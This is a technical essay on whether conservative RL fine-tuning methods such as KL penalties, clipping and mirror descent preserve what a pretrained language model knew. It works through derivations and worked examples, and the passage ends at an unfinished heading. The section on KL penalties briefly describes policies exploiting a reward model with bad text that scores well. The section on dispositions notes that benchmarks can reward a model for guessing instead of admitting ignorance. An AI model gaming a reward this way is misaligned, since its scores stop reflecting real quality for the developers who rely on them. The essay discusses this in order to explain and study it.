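# Do conservative policy updates preserve what a pretrained model knew?

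## Conservative updates and what they are meant to preserve

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge and skill in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further, on much less data, to follow instructions, solve harder problems or decline certain requests. A neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Most fine-tuning methods in use today are conservative, meaning that they limit how much the model can change in one update or over a whole run. Engineers introduced these limits mainly for reasons other than protecting older abilities, so whether a model that changes only a little also loses only a little is a separate question.

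### From imitation to reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns each situation a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is a complete response y, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it.

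Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses. Developers collect prompts and responses written by people or another model, then adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. Some may be responses the model would almost never have produced itself.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and receives a numerical reward for each. The reward comes either from a checker, such as a program that compares the final answer with the known answer, or from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements of which response is better. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated gradient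 is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. REINFORCE therefore doesn't directly raise the probability of a good response that the model never samples. That response can still lose probability, since the probabilities of all responses sum to one.

RL usually follows SFT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): first SFT, then a reward model, then RL. So the "base model" in RLHF, where RL starts and which conservative methods keep the policy close to, is already instruction-tuned. If SFT destroyed something the pretrained model had, staying close to the SFT model will not bring it back.

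### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The standard measure of distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) ),

in units called nats. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The average runs over outcomes drawn from P, the distribution named first, and for that reason the order matters.

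Suppose a base model answers a prompt by method A with probability 0.9 and by method B with probability 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these probabilities to 0.999 and 0.001. Reverse KL, KL(new policy || base model), is 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.9) + 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.1), or about 0.10 nats. Forward KL, KL(base model || new policy), is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.001), or about 0.37 nats. If the new policy drops method B altogether, reverse KL rises only slightly, to 0.105 nats, while forward KL becomes infinite. If the base model had used method B only one time in a hundred, dropping it would give a reverse KL of about 0.01 nats.

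Reverse KL is the larger of the two when an update adds a method rather than removing one. If the base model had used method B one time in a thousand and the new policy one time in ten, reverse KL would have been 0.37. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that minimising forward KL makes the new policy cover everything the reference does, while minimising reverse KL concentrates it where the reference already puts most of its probability. Reverse KL is nonetheless the default in the original form of GRPO (an algorithm described below) and in popular RL software, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). It is convenient because it is averaged over responses from the model being trained, which an RL run has to generate anyway.

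The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The KL between two policies on a prompt is therefore the sum of the KLs between their next-token distributions, averaged over responses sampled from the first policy. A difference of 0.001 nats per token is hard to notice, but over a 5,000-token chain of reasoning it adds up to 5 nats, which means a typical response from the new policy is about 150 times as probable under that policy as under the base model. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

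### Limits on each step

One family of conservative methods limits how much a single update can change the model. In each round of RL on a language model, the current model writes a batch of responses, and the learner takes one or more gradient steps on them. The further the model moves during those steps, the less the batch represents what it would now write. To limit this mismatch, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, maximises the estimated gain subject to a cap on the divergence between the new policy and the one that wrote the batch. In theory, updates within that cap are guaranteed to improve the true objective.

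TRPO needs second-order computations that are too expensive for large models. Its successor of 2017, proximal policy optimization (PPO), approximates the region by clipping. For each token it forms the ratio r of the new probability to the old one and maximises

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where A, the advantage, is how much better the response did than expected. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good response stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by a fifth. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping but drops the extra network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average.

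Clipping is a rough stand-in for a limit on divergence. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, give two cases. A token that goes from a probability of 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, far over the limit, though hardly any probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and passes the usual test, though nearly a fifth of the probability has moved to other tokens. Once a token is past the limit in the harmful direction, clipping only switches off its gradient and does not pull it back. Their method replaces the clip with a smooth penalty on the absolute change in probability. Clip widths are also not comparable across algorithms. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, clips one ratio for the whole response. According to the practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), its workable width is about 0.0003, and using GRPO's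 0.2 crashes the run at once.

The reference point of these limits matters most for preservation. TRPO, PPO and GRPO's clip all measure distance from the policy that generated the latest batch, and the next round replaces that policy with a newer one. They therefore limit how much the policy changes in each round, but not how much it changes in total. If a token with probability 0.5 lost a fifth of its probability in every round, each change would stay within the limit, yet the probability would be below 0.006 after twenty rounds, and real runs last for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

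### A penalty for leaving the base model

The other family uses a fixed anchor: a reference policy, usually the base model π₀, that stays the same from the first step to the last. The objective becomes reward minus beta times reverse KL:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π || π₀),

with prompts x from the training set and responses y from π. The coefficient β is a price, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, here in units of reward per nat. Since the base model itself pays nothing, the best policy never moves further than the reward it gains divided by β. That bound can be very loose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.01, it allows 100 nats. Making certain a response that the base model gave once in a million tries takes 13.8 nats, for a charge of 0.14 against a possible gain of 1.

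RLHF needed the penalty mainly because a reward model is reliable only on text like its training text. A policy that optimises the reward hard enough learns to produce bad responses that score well. Manning's *Regularization*, a textbook chapter, lists the symptoms as repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematics that can be followed but reaches wildly wrong answers. Keeping the policy near the SFT model keeps its responses close to text that the reward model can score reliably. The chapter also counts worse performance outside the training distribution among the harms of over-optimisation, so preserving old abilities was part of the case for the penalty, though not the main part.

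PPO-based RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss, which keeps it out of the advantage calculation.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, contains the same penalty implicitly. It uses neither a reward model nor sampling, only pairs of responses of which people preferred one. The starting point is a property of the policy that maximises the objective above: β times the log-ratio between it and the base model equals the reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. (The identity is older than DPO and more general; Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, fits it directly by least squares, with the anchor at the policy that generated the data.) Two responses to one prompt share the constant, so it cancels in the comparison. DPO can then train the policy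 on the loss

−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the other one and σ the logistic function. The base model appears in both denominators, which is all that remains of the KL term. Because only the difference between the two log-ratios counts, the loss can go down while both responses become less probable and the freed probability goes to text outside the data.

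A KL penalty can be measured from a recent policy instead of a fixed one. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains small models from scratch and penalizes KL divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse. The models had no pretrained knowledge to preserve, so the penalty served only to keep training stable.

### What open recipes do

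Huang and colleagues find little consensus among the recipes for leading open models, even on which objective to optimise. The recipes clearly differ on the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published system for training models on long chains of reasoning, removed the penalty on the grounds that such models diverge far from their starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. It also uses a rule to reward correct final answers, which leaves no reward model to exploit. Both points concern the trained task, so they don't establish what the model loses on other tasks by diverging.

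Other developers keep the KL penalty but periodically update its reference model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, replaced the reference with the latest policy at intervals, because the policy moves far from the original reference over thousands of training steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does the same because, as training goes on, the KL term comes to dominate the loss and the updates shrink. Huang and colleagues give a theoretical defence of these resets and group the methods behind the Kimi models with them. A reset lets learning continue, but the penalty then ignores all earlier drift, and after two or three resets it no longer refers to the base model.

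*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combines clipping with a KL term whose strength varies by subject, and finds that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none. The technical reports of 2026 rely even less on keeping the policy close to a fixed reference model. The RL objective in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) has no KL term, and its clipping bounds start at 0.2 and 5.0, so a token may become five times as probable before the limit applies. Engineers adjust the bounds during the run to keep the policy's entropy, the spread of its choices, in a normal range. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate specialists with GRPO and distils more than ten of them into a final model, which writes responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities by minimising reverse KL to each. This is the familiar KL formula, but RL has already changed the reference models.

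Smaller studies from November 2026 differ on whether to use a penalty. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) keeps one with β = 0.01 over 410 rounds, while *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) trains its specialists for 300 steps with clipping alone. *What Broke & Why* advises a coefficient of at least 0.001. The trade-off appears in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), which tried eleven configurations on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Reward declined in a run with β = 0.01, a run with no penalty ended in catastrophic forgetting, and the best run used 0.005. This is weak evidence that the penalty prevents forgetting, because the run that forgot also had five times the learning rate of the run whose reward declined.

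When developers explicitly discuss forgetting, they often use methods other than KL to address it. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together in a single RL stage because training in separate stages tends to make a model forget what it learned in earlier ones.

### Four things a model might keep

To check whether fine-tuning did damage, researchers usually compare a model's average benchmark score before and after. They take one or a few responses to each of a fixed set of questions and mark them right or wrong. The average measures *performance on other tasks*, such as whether a model fine-tuned on mathematics can still translate or write code, but only loosely, because a gain on one benchmark can hide a loss on another. Three other things can change substantially while the average holds steady or rises.

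*Stored knowledge* is what the weights contain, whether or not the model produces it when asked in the ordinary way. After fine-tuning, a wrong answer may mean that the model has lost the fact, or that its new style of response no longer leads to it. Changing the prompt can help distinguish the two; DeepSeek puts 25 worked examples before each factual question when it tests its pretrained models. Models can also differ widely in knowledge while scoring alike on the skills that fill most benchmark suites. The pretrained models behind DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score 87.6 and 87.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, but 28.3 and 55.2 on the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified. These are two different models, not one model before and after fine-tuning, but the comparison suggests that a reasoning score could stay the same while a model lost knowledge.

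*Coverage* is how readily a model produces a correct response when sampled repeatedly. Huang and colleagues define it as the average over prompts of 1/π(correct | x), the expected number of tries until the first success, so lower is better. Suppose the base model solves one problem half the time and another one time in ten. Its average accuracy is 30 per cent, and its coverage is (2 + 10)/2 = 6 tries. If RL then makes the model always solve the first problem and never the second, accuracy rises to 50 per cent, which counts as an improvement on a benchmark. But the new policy can no longer solve the second problem in any number of tries, whereas the base model would have solved it 97 per cent of the time if given 32.

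*Dispositions* are stable tendencies in behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, admitting ignorance or giving varied answers to an open question. Accuracy tests mostly do not include harmful requests or open questions, and they can reward a model for no longer admitting ignorance. A model that knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and says that it does not know the other 40 scores 60. If fine-tuning makes it guess on those 40, and one guess in ten is correct, it scores 64.

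## What mirror descent and proximal-point theory prove

Suppose an optimiser has the reward for every response to a prompt and can set each response's probability separately. Real training meets neither condition, but in this idealised case the best conservative update has an exact formula. The formula shows what remains of the base model after many such updates.

The formula comes from two families of optimisation methods. Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin set out in *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization* (1983), replaces the objective with its linear approximation at the current point and subtracts a penalty for moving away. A proximal-point method subtracts the same penalty from the full objective. Censor and Zenios (1992) and Chen and Teboulle (1993) extended proximal-point methods to Bregman divergences, a class of distance-like measures that includes KL.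 Expected reward, Σ π(y) r(y), is linear in the probabilities, so the linear approximation is exact and the two methods take the same step.

### The exact step

Fix one prompt and let π_t be the current policy. The next policy is the one that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/η) · KL(π || π_t),

where η is the step size: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty. To solve this, define a new distribution

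q(y) = π_t(y) · e^{η r(y)} / Z, with Z = Σ π_t(y) · e^{η r(y)},

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting ln q = ln π_t + ηr − ln Z into the objective turns it into

(1/η) · ln Z − (1/η) · KL(π || q).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals q and negative otherwise. The best next policy is therefore q, which is the old probability times e^{ηr}, rescaled. Zhang points out that the reinforcement-learning algorithms relative entropy policy search (2010) and maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (2018) take the same improvement step.

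The update multiplies the probabilities of two responses with equal rewards by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A response with zero probability under the old policy stays at zero, while any other response keeps a positive probability after any finite number of steps, though that probability can get extremely close to zero.

### Many small steps and one weak penalty

A second step multiplies by e^{ηr} again. After T steps,

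π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^{ηT r(y)},

where ∝ means "equal up to rescaling". All the intermediate policies have dropped out. Huang and colleagues prove this by induction, and *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the version for step sizes that vary, in which the sum of the step sizes replaces ηT.

The fixed-anchor objective, reward minus β · KL(π || π₀), is the same problem with π₀ in place of π_t and β in place of 1/η. Its solution is proportional to π₀(y) · e^{r(y)/β}. So T steps with a moving anchor end at exactly the policy that a single fixed anchor would give with

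β = 1/(ηT).

With η = 0.01, a hundred steps are equivalent to a fixed penalty of β = 1, which is strong when rewards run from 0 to 1. Ten thousand steps are equivalent to β = 0.01. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same policy, so small steps slow the drift from the base model but don't bound it.

The KL of each step is a poor guide to the total drift. Suppose the base model answers a prompt correctly half the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training takes ten steps with η = 0.1. Each step has a KL of at most about 0.00125 nats, and the ten add up to 0.012. But the KL between the last policy and the base model is 0.11 nats, almost ten times that sum. Over short distances KL grows with the square of the distance, so ten equal steps in the same direction give roughly a hundred times the KL of one.

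The same arithmetic applies to runs that keep a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference, as DeepSeek-R1 did. If training converges between resets, each stage adds 1/β to the exponent, so five stages at β = 0.01 produce the same model as one stage at β = 0.002.

Stopping early should then have the same effect as a fixed penalty, since a run that stops when ηT reaches 1/β ends at the same policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) offers some practical support, saying that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping a run once it reaches a chosen KL. It also cites a finding that the penalty gives a higher reward model score at a given KL, but no higher true reward.

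### A worked example

Let a base model have four possible responses to a prompt. A (probability 0.4) and B (0.1) are correct and earn 1; C (0.3) and D (0.2) are wrong and earn 0. The exact formula gives:

| ηT | A | B | C | D | Correct in total | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.146 | 0.161 | 0.108 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
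| 5 | 0.795 | 0.199 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.993 | 0.653 |
| → ∞ | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |

A stays four times as likely as B throughout, so the less common correct method doubles in probability along with the common one. Reverse KL levels off at ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however long training continues. With this kind of reward, drift is limited because the reward can't increase further once every response is correct. The limit doesn't come from the step size.

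This outcome depends on an exact tie between A and B. Suppose B's reward is 0.9 instead, perhaps because a reward model scores its style slightly lower. The ratio of A to B is then 4 · e^{0.1·ηT}, which is only 6.6 to 1 at ηT = 5 but about 594 to 1 at ηT = 50. B's probability first rises to 0.15 near ηT = 2.5, then falls to 0.0017 at ηT = 50. A fixed anchor with β = 0.02 gives the same result as ηT = 50. With β = 0.01, the ratio would be about 88,000 to 1.

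Small differences in reward have large effects because the formula divides them by β before exponentiating. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 produces many exact ties, while a reward model gives almost every response a different score. With a reward model, exact mirror descent would therefore converge to the single highest-scoring response unless it had a fixed anchor or a stopping point.

### Both penalties at once

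Many recipes combine a limit on each step with a penalty for leaving the base model. The next policy then maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π || π₀) − (1/η) · KL(π || π_t).

Setting the derivative to zero and collecting the logarithms gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^λ · ( π₀ · e^{r/β} )^{1−λ}, with λ = 1/(1 + βη).

This is a weighted geometric mean of the current policy and the optimum for the fixed anchor alone. Each step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If π_t is proportional to π₀ · e^{s r}, the exponent s starts at zero and after T steps has reached

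s_T = (1 − λ^T)/β.

It increases towards a limit of 1/β. The step size affects only how quickly the policy gets near that limit, not the limit itself.

With β = 0.02 and η = 0.1, the exponent after 100 steps is 9.1 with the fixed anchor and 10 without it, so the anchor has had little effect. After 500 steps the exponents are 32 and 50, and after 5,000 they are 50 and 500. The limit on each step is therefore the main restraint on the policy in short runs, but only the fixed anchor still restrains it in long ones.

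Mirror descent, which linearises the objective, no longer gives the same updates as the proximal-point method here, because the KL penalty isn't linear in the probabilities. It replaces the reward by r − β · ln(π_t/π₀). *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) derives the same form for the natural gradient, described below. The policy stops changing when this quantity is the same for every response. That happens only when π is proportional to π₀ · e^{r/β}, so mirror descent has the same limit as the proximal-point method.

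### The nearest successful policy

When rewards are 0 or 1, the policy in the last row of the table is the base model conditioned on success, with wrong responses removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled to sum to 1. Sampling from the base model until a checker accepts the response would give exactly this distribution.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, mainly an experimental comparison of RL with imitation, prove that this is also the successful policy closest to the base model in reverse KL. For any policy π that gives only correct responses,

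KL(π || π₀) = KL(π || π₀ conditioned on success) + ln(1/p₀),

where p₀ is the base model's probability of being correct. The second term is the same for every such π, and the first is zero only for the conditioned base model. In the example the minimum is ln(1/0.5), or ln 2. A policy that always answers A pays ln 2.5, about 0.92 nats, and one that always answers B pays 2.3. All three are perfectly accurate, so reward alone can't choose between them.

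For exact mirror descent, a similar result holds throughout training and for any rewards. The policy after T steps maximises reward minus β · KL(π || π₀), with β = 1/(ηT). No other policy with at least as much reward can have a smaller reverse KL from π₀, because it would then score higher on this objective. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves a counterpart for linear regression with more parameters than data. Among all the solutions that fit the data perfectly, mirror descent converges to the one with the smallest Bregman divergence from its starting point.

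"Closest" here means closest in reverse KL. Forward KL is infinite for every fully successful policy in the example, because all of them assign zero probability to C and D.

Huang and colleagues also bound how quickly exact mirror descent gets there. After t steps, the expected reward is below the maximum by at most

E[ ln(1/p₀(x)) ] / (ηt),

where p₀(x) is the base model's probability of giving a best-scoring response to prompt x and the average runs over training prompts. At each step, η times the remaining shortfall is at most the gain in ln p, where p is the current probability of a best-scoring response. Since p can't exceed 1, all those gains together come to at most ln(1/p₀). The shortfall also never grows from one step to the next, and dividing by t gives the bound. It is loose in the example, where it allows a shortfall of 0.14 at ηT = 5 and the true figure is 0.007. What matters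 more is that the base model enters only through a logarithm. A prompt on which it succeeds once in a million tries needs, by this bound, only six times as many steps as one on which it succeeds once in ten.

The proof also shows that, on every trained prompt, the probability of a response with the highest reward does not fall at any step. This is a strong guarantee of preservation, but only for those responses. It doesn't cover B when B earns 0.9, so B's probability can still fall almost to zero.

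### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the fixed-anchor solution as a Bayesian posterior. The base model is the prior, and e^{r/β} is the weight of the evidence from the reward. Maximising reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the trained policy to that posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior.

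Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why a KL penalty maintains the original model's fluency and diversity. Pure reward maximisation has no term for either and, when one sequence scores highest, puts all the probability on that sequence, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A posterior instead keeps the prior's relative probabilities for sequences that the evidence doesn't distinguish, so A remains four times as likely as B.

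The strength of this protection depends on β. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response's probability can fall by more than a factor of e^{1/β}. That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. At the smaller β, the posterior still gives some probability to every response that the prior did, but nobody could find most of them by sampling.

In the Bayesian reading, a moving anchor is odd because each step takes the last posterior as its new prior and updates on the same reward again. Over T steps, this is like counting one dataset T times and growing more certain without learning anything new. With a fixed anchor, the evidence counts once, at a weight the developer chooses.

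Korbak and colleagues note that in RLHF experiments, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model, which their account does not yet explain. The exact formula predicts this relation, at least for small changes. Let s be the exponent and Var(r) the variance of the reward under the base model. The gain in reward is then about s · Var(r) and the KL is about s² · Var(r)/2, so the gain is about √(2 · Var(r) · KL). If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution, the relation is exact for changes of any size. The match is modest evidence that real RLHF runs follow a path roughly like the theoretical one.

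### Plain gradient steps take another path

Models compute response probabilities from adjustable parameters. In the simplest case, each response has one parameter, a score or logit θ(y), and a softmax turns these logits into probabilities, so π(y) is proportional to e^{θ(y)}. The exact mirror-descent step here adds η · r(y) to each logit, so A and B rise together.

An ordinary gradient step does something else. The gradient of expected reward with respect to a logit is

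π(y) · ( r(y) − r̄ ),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The factor π(y) is the difference. At the start of the example, A's logit rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and B's at only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, though both responses are correct and earn the same. The more common response pulls ahead because it is more common. Natural gradient descent removes the factor by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the logits changes the distribution. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, the result for softmax policies is the multiplicative-weights update, which for a single prompt is the mirror-descent step. The same work cites a construction in which plain softmax gradients need at least exponential time to get even moderately close to the optimum.

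*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyzes plain gradient updates on a softmax mixture of fixed policies, but the algebra is the same for single responses. If two options earn the same maximal reward and one starts out ahead, its lead keeps growing. Plain gradient updates keep the difference between e^{−θ(B)} and e^{−θ(A)} constant, whereas mirror descent would keep their ratio constant.

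Solving their equations for the example shows that the plain-gradient policy is 6.9 times as likely to answer A as B when the share of correct responses reaches 0.731. At 0.993, it is 88 times as likely to answer A, and the probability of B has fallen from 0.1 to 0.011. When mirror descent reaches 0.993, A is still 4 times as likely as B, and B has a probability of 0.199. The plain-gradient policy has also moved further by that point, 0.83 nats against 0.65, and in the limit it always answers A.

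Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every way of dividing the probability among correct responses is equally optimal under the reward, so the training dynamics determine the division. For GRPO, they find that the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct responses' probabilities is proportional to the difference between their current probabilities, the same feedback as in the plain gradient.

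Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the same dynamics in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, but their conclusion that maximising expected reward causes the collapse, whatever the optimisation algorithm, is too strong. Their theorem assumes plain gradient ascent on softmax logits. Mirror descent maximises the same expected reward and keeps A and B at 4 to 1.

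A fixed anchor matters more under plain gradients than under mirror descent. The objective with a fixed penalty has a single optimum, proportional to π₀ · e^{r/β}, where the ratio of A to B is 4 to 1 regardless of the method. If the ratio rises above that during training, the penalty eventually brings it back down. This may take a very long time. Huang and colleagues prove that even with such a penalty, plain gradient ascent can pass through policies that almost never give the best response.

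A penalty that refers only to the latest policy has no such pull. In the strictest on-policy case, where the learner takes one gradient step per batch and then resets the reference, the penalty has no effect, because KL(π || π_t) is at its minimum when π equals π_t and its gradient there is zero. The run is then plain gradient ascent with a small learning rate. The link to mirror descent holds only if the learner takes enough steps against the same reference to nearly solve each penalised problem.

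### What the nearest-policy theorem assumes

According to the main theorem in *RL's Razor*, policy gradient methods converge to the successful policy closest to the starting point, even without a KL penalty. This seems to contradict the analysis above. The apparent contradiction comes from how the proof models a policy-gradient step.

The proof alternates two operations. The first conditions the current policy on success. The second picks, from the policies the model can represent, the one that best imitates the conditioned policy. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, at the current policy, the gradient of the RL objective points in the same direction as the gradient of this imitation loss. They treat training as if it completed the imitation in every round, so convergence to the nearest solution follows from classical work on alternating projections, which they trace to Csiszár (1984) and,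 for inexact steps, to Gunawardana and Byrne (2005).

The appendix to *RL's Razor* lists the conditions:

- There are finitely many responses, and rewards are 0 or 1.
- The representable policies form an exponential family, a class that includes the softmax with one logit per response, and every policy in it gives every response some probability.
- Some policy in the family is always correct.
- The imitation step is exact in every round, or its errors over the whole run add up to a finite total.

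The second and third conditions can't both hold literally when some responses are wrong, because an always-correct policy gives those responses zero probability. So the theorem makes sense only for policies that approach perfect success.

Plain gradient steps break the last condition. A single step leaves most of the imitation undone, with an error at least as large as the remaining failure rate. Under plain softmax gradients, that rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the errors over all steps have an infinite sum. The four-response example satisfies the other conditions in the limiting sense, but plain gradient steps converge to "always A" rather than the nearest successful policy.

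Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent do not in general form an exponential family, so training may not reach the exact KL-minimal solution. They regard the theorem as an explanation for a bias observed in practical algorithms. The theorem does support the weaker claim that training on the model's own successful responses gives the model a nearby target in each round, whereas imitating responses from elsewhere may give it a distant one.

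### How closely practice can follow the exact step

The exact step requires Z, an average over every possible response, which no one can compute for a language model. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) analyse the shortcut used for the Kimi models, which replaces the logarithm of Z with the average reward. They find that the shortcut is the exact solution to a different problem, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The extra penalty makes updates more conservative when the model rarely succeeds. With a success rate of 10 per cent and η = 50, the exact step would multiply the probability of each wrong response by about 2 × 10⁻²¹, and the shortcut by about 0.007. In the solution they derive, a response's factor still depends only on its reward, so the ratio between the probabilities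 of equally rewarded responses stays the same. The shortcut therefore changes the speed of the update without favouring A over B.

Applying the step token by token introduces a small error. Zhang shows that token-level steps multiply to the whole-response formula only if the normalising constants add up to the same total along every response. If A and C begin with one token and B and D with another, a single token-level step with η = 1 changes the ratio of A to B from 4 to 4.03. The error shrinks with the step size, because the token advantages along a response add up to its reward minus the average.

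Solving each step only approximately is also safe if the errors are small enough. Huang and colleagues prove that if every new policy is close enough in KL to the exact one, the convergence rate stays almost the same, and on most prompts every policy in the run gives best-scoring responses at least half as often as the base model. For a run of 100 steps from a base model that needs six tries on average to give a best-scoring response, the tolerance is only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats per step, and the guarantee then covers about 79 per cent of prompts. This condition is sufficient but may be much stricter than necessary. Huang and colleagues also show that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, with a KL penalty and regular resets of its reference, can meet it when training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features. Whether clipping alone, without a KL penalty, gives the same protection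 is an open question.

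## Why closeness on the training prompts does not protect other prompts

The results above take one prompt at a time and cover only prompts that appear in training. In the idealised setting, each prompt has its own probabilities, so an update on one prompt leaves the answers to all others unchanged. A neural network instead computes every answer from the same weights, so changing them for one prompt also changes its answers to others. Without shared weights, practice on ten thousand mathematics problems would not help with the next one. But sharing weights also allows fine-tuning to damage abilities it never targeted, and a KL penalty computed on the training prompts doesn't measure that damage.

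### What a KL budget guarantees on one prompt

Suppose the reverse KL on a prompt is at most ε nats. Sorting the responses into two groups, such as correct and wrong, can only lower the KL. So if the base model is correct with probability p and the new policy with probability q, then

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ε.

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, accuracy can't fall below about 74 per cent, which is a weak guarantee. The earlier shift from 90 to 99.9 per cent has about the same KL, so the KL alone doesn't show whether the policy got better or worse.

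| Change on one prompt | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 90% to 74% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A response of probability 0.05 disappears | 0.051 | infinite |
| A one-in-a-million response rises to 1.2% | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| A behaviour falls from 99% to 1% | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Reverse KL penalises new behaviour more heavily than lost behaviour. Deleting a response that the base model gave one time in twenty incurs half the penalty of raising a one-in-a-million response to 1.2 per cent. This suits a penalty meant to protect the reward model from strange text, but preserving what the model could already do calls for the opposite weighting.

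The penalty is also an average over training prompts, not a limit on each one, so it can stay small even if the model changes a lot on a few of them. Cutting a behaviour's probability from 99 to 1 per cent adds 4.5 nats of KL on that prompt, but if this happens on one prompt in a thousand, it adds only 0.0045 nats to the average. A run with an average KL of 0.1 nats could make the same change on one prompt in 45 and leave the others unchanged.

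The rarer a kind of prompt is in training, the more loosely the average KL over the training prompts limits the KL on that kind. If it makes up one thousandth of the training prompts, its own KL can be up to a thousand times the average. If it never appears in training, the average sets no limit on its KL.

### Two runs with the same KL

A model with two adjustable weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose the base model succeeds 88 per cent of the time on every prompt, a log-odds of 2. Adding u to the first weight and v to the second changes the log-odds by 2u + v on training prompts and by u − 2v on all others.

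One run ends at u = 1.2 and v = 0.6. Log-odds on the training prompts rise by 3, which brings the success rate there to 99.3 per cent, and nothing changes on the other prompts. A second run ends at u = 1 and v = 1. It makes the same gain on the training prompts, but log-odds on the other prompts fall by 1, and success there drops from 88 to 73 per cent. The two policies are identical on every training prompt, so on those prompts they earn the same reward and have the same KL from the base model, in either direction. The two runs therefore score the same under the penalised objective for any coefficient β.

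Plain gradient ascent would take the first path, because the gradient of 2u + v points along (2, 1). An optimiser such as Adam would take roughly the second path, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately and so tends to move both weights by similar amounts. Forgetting can therefore depend on details of the optimiser that are unrelated to reward or KL.

### KL on the old task's prompts

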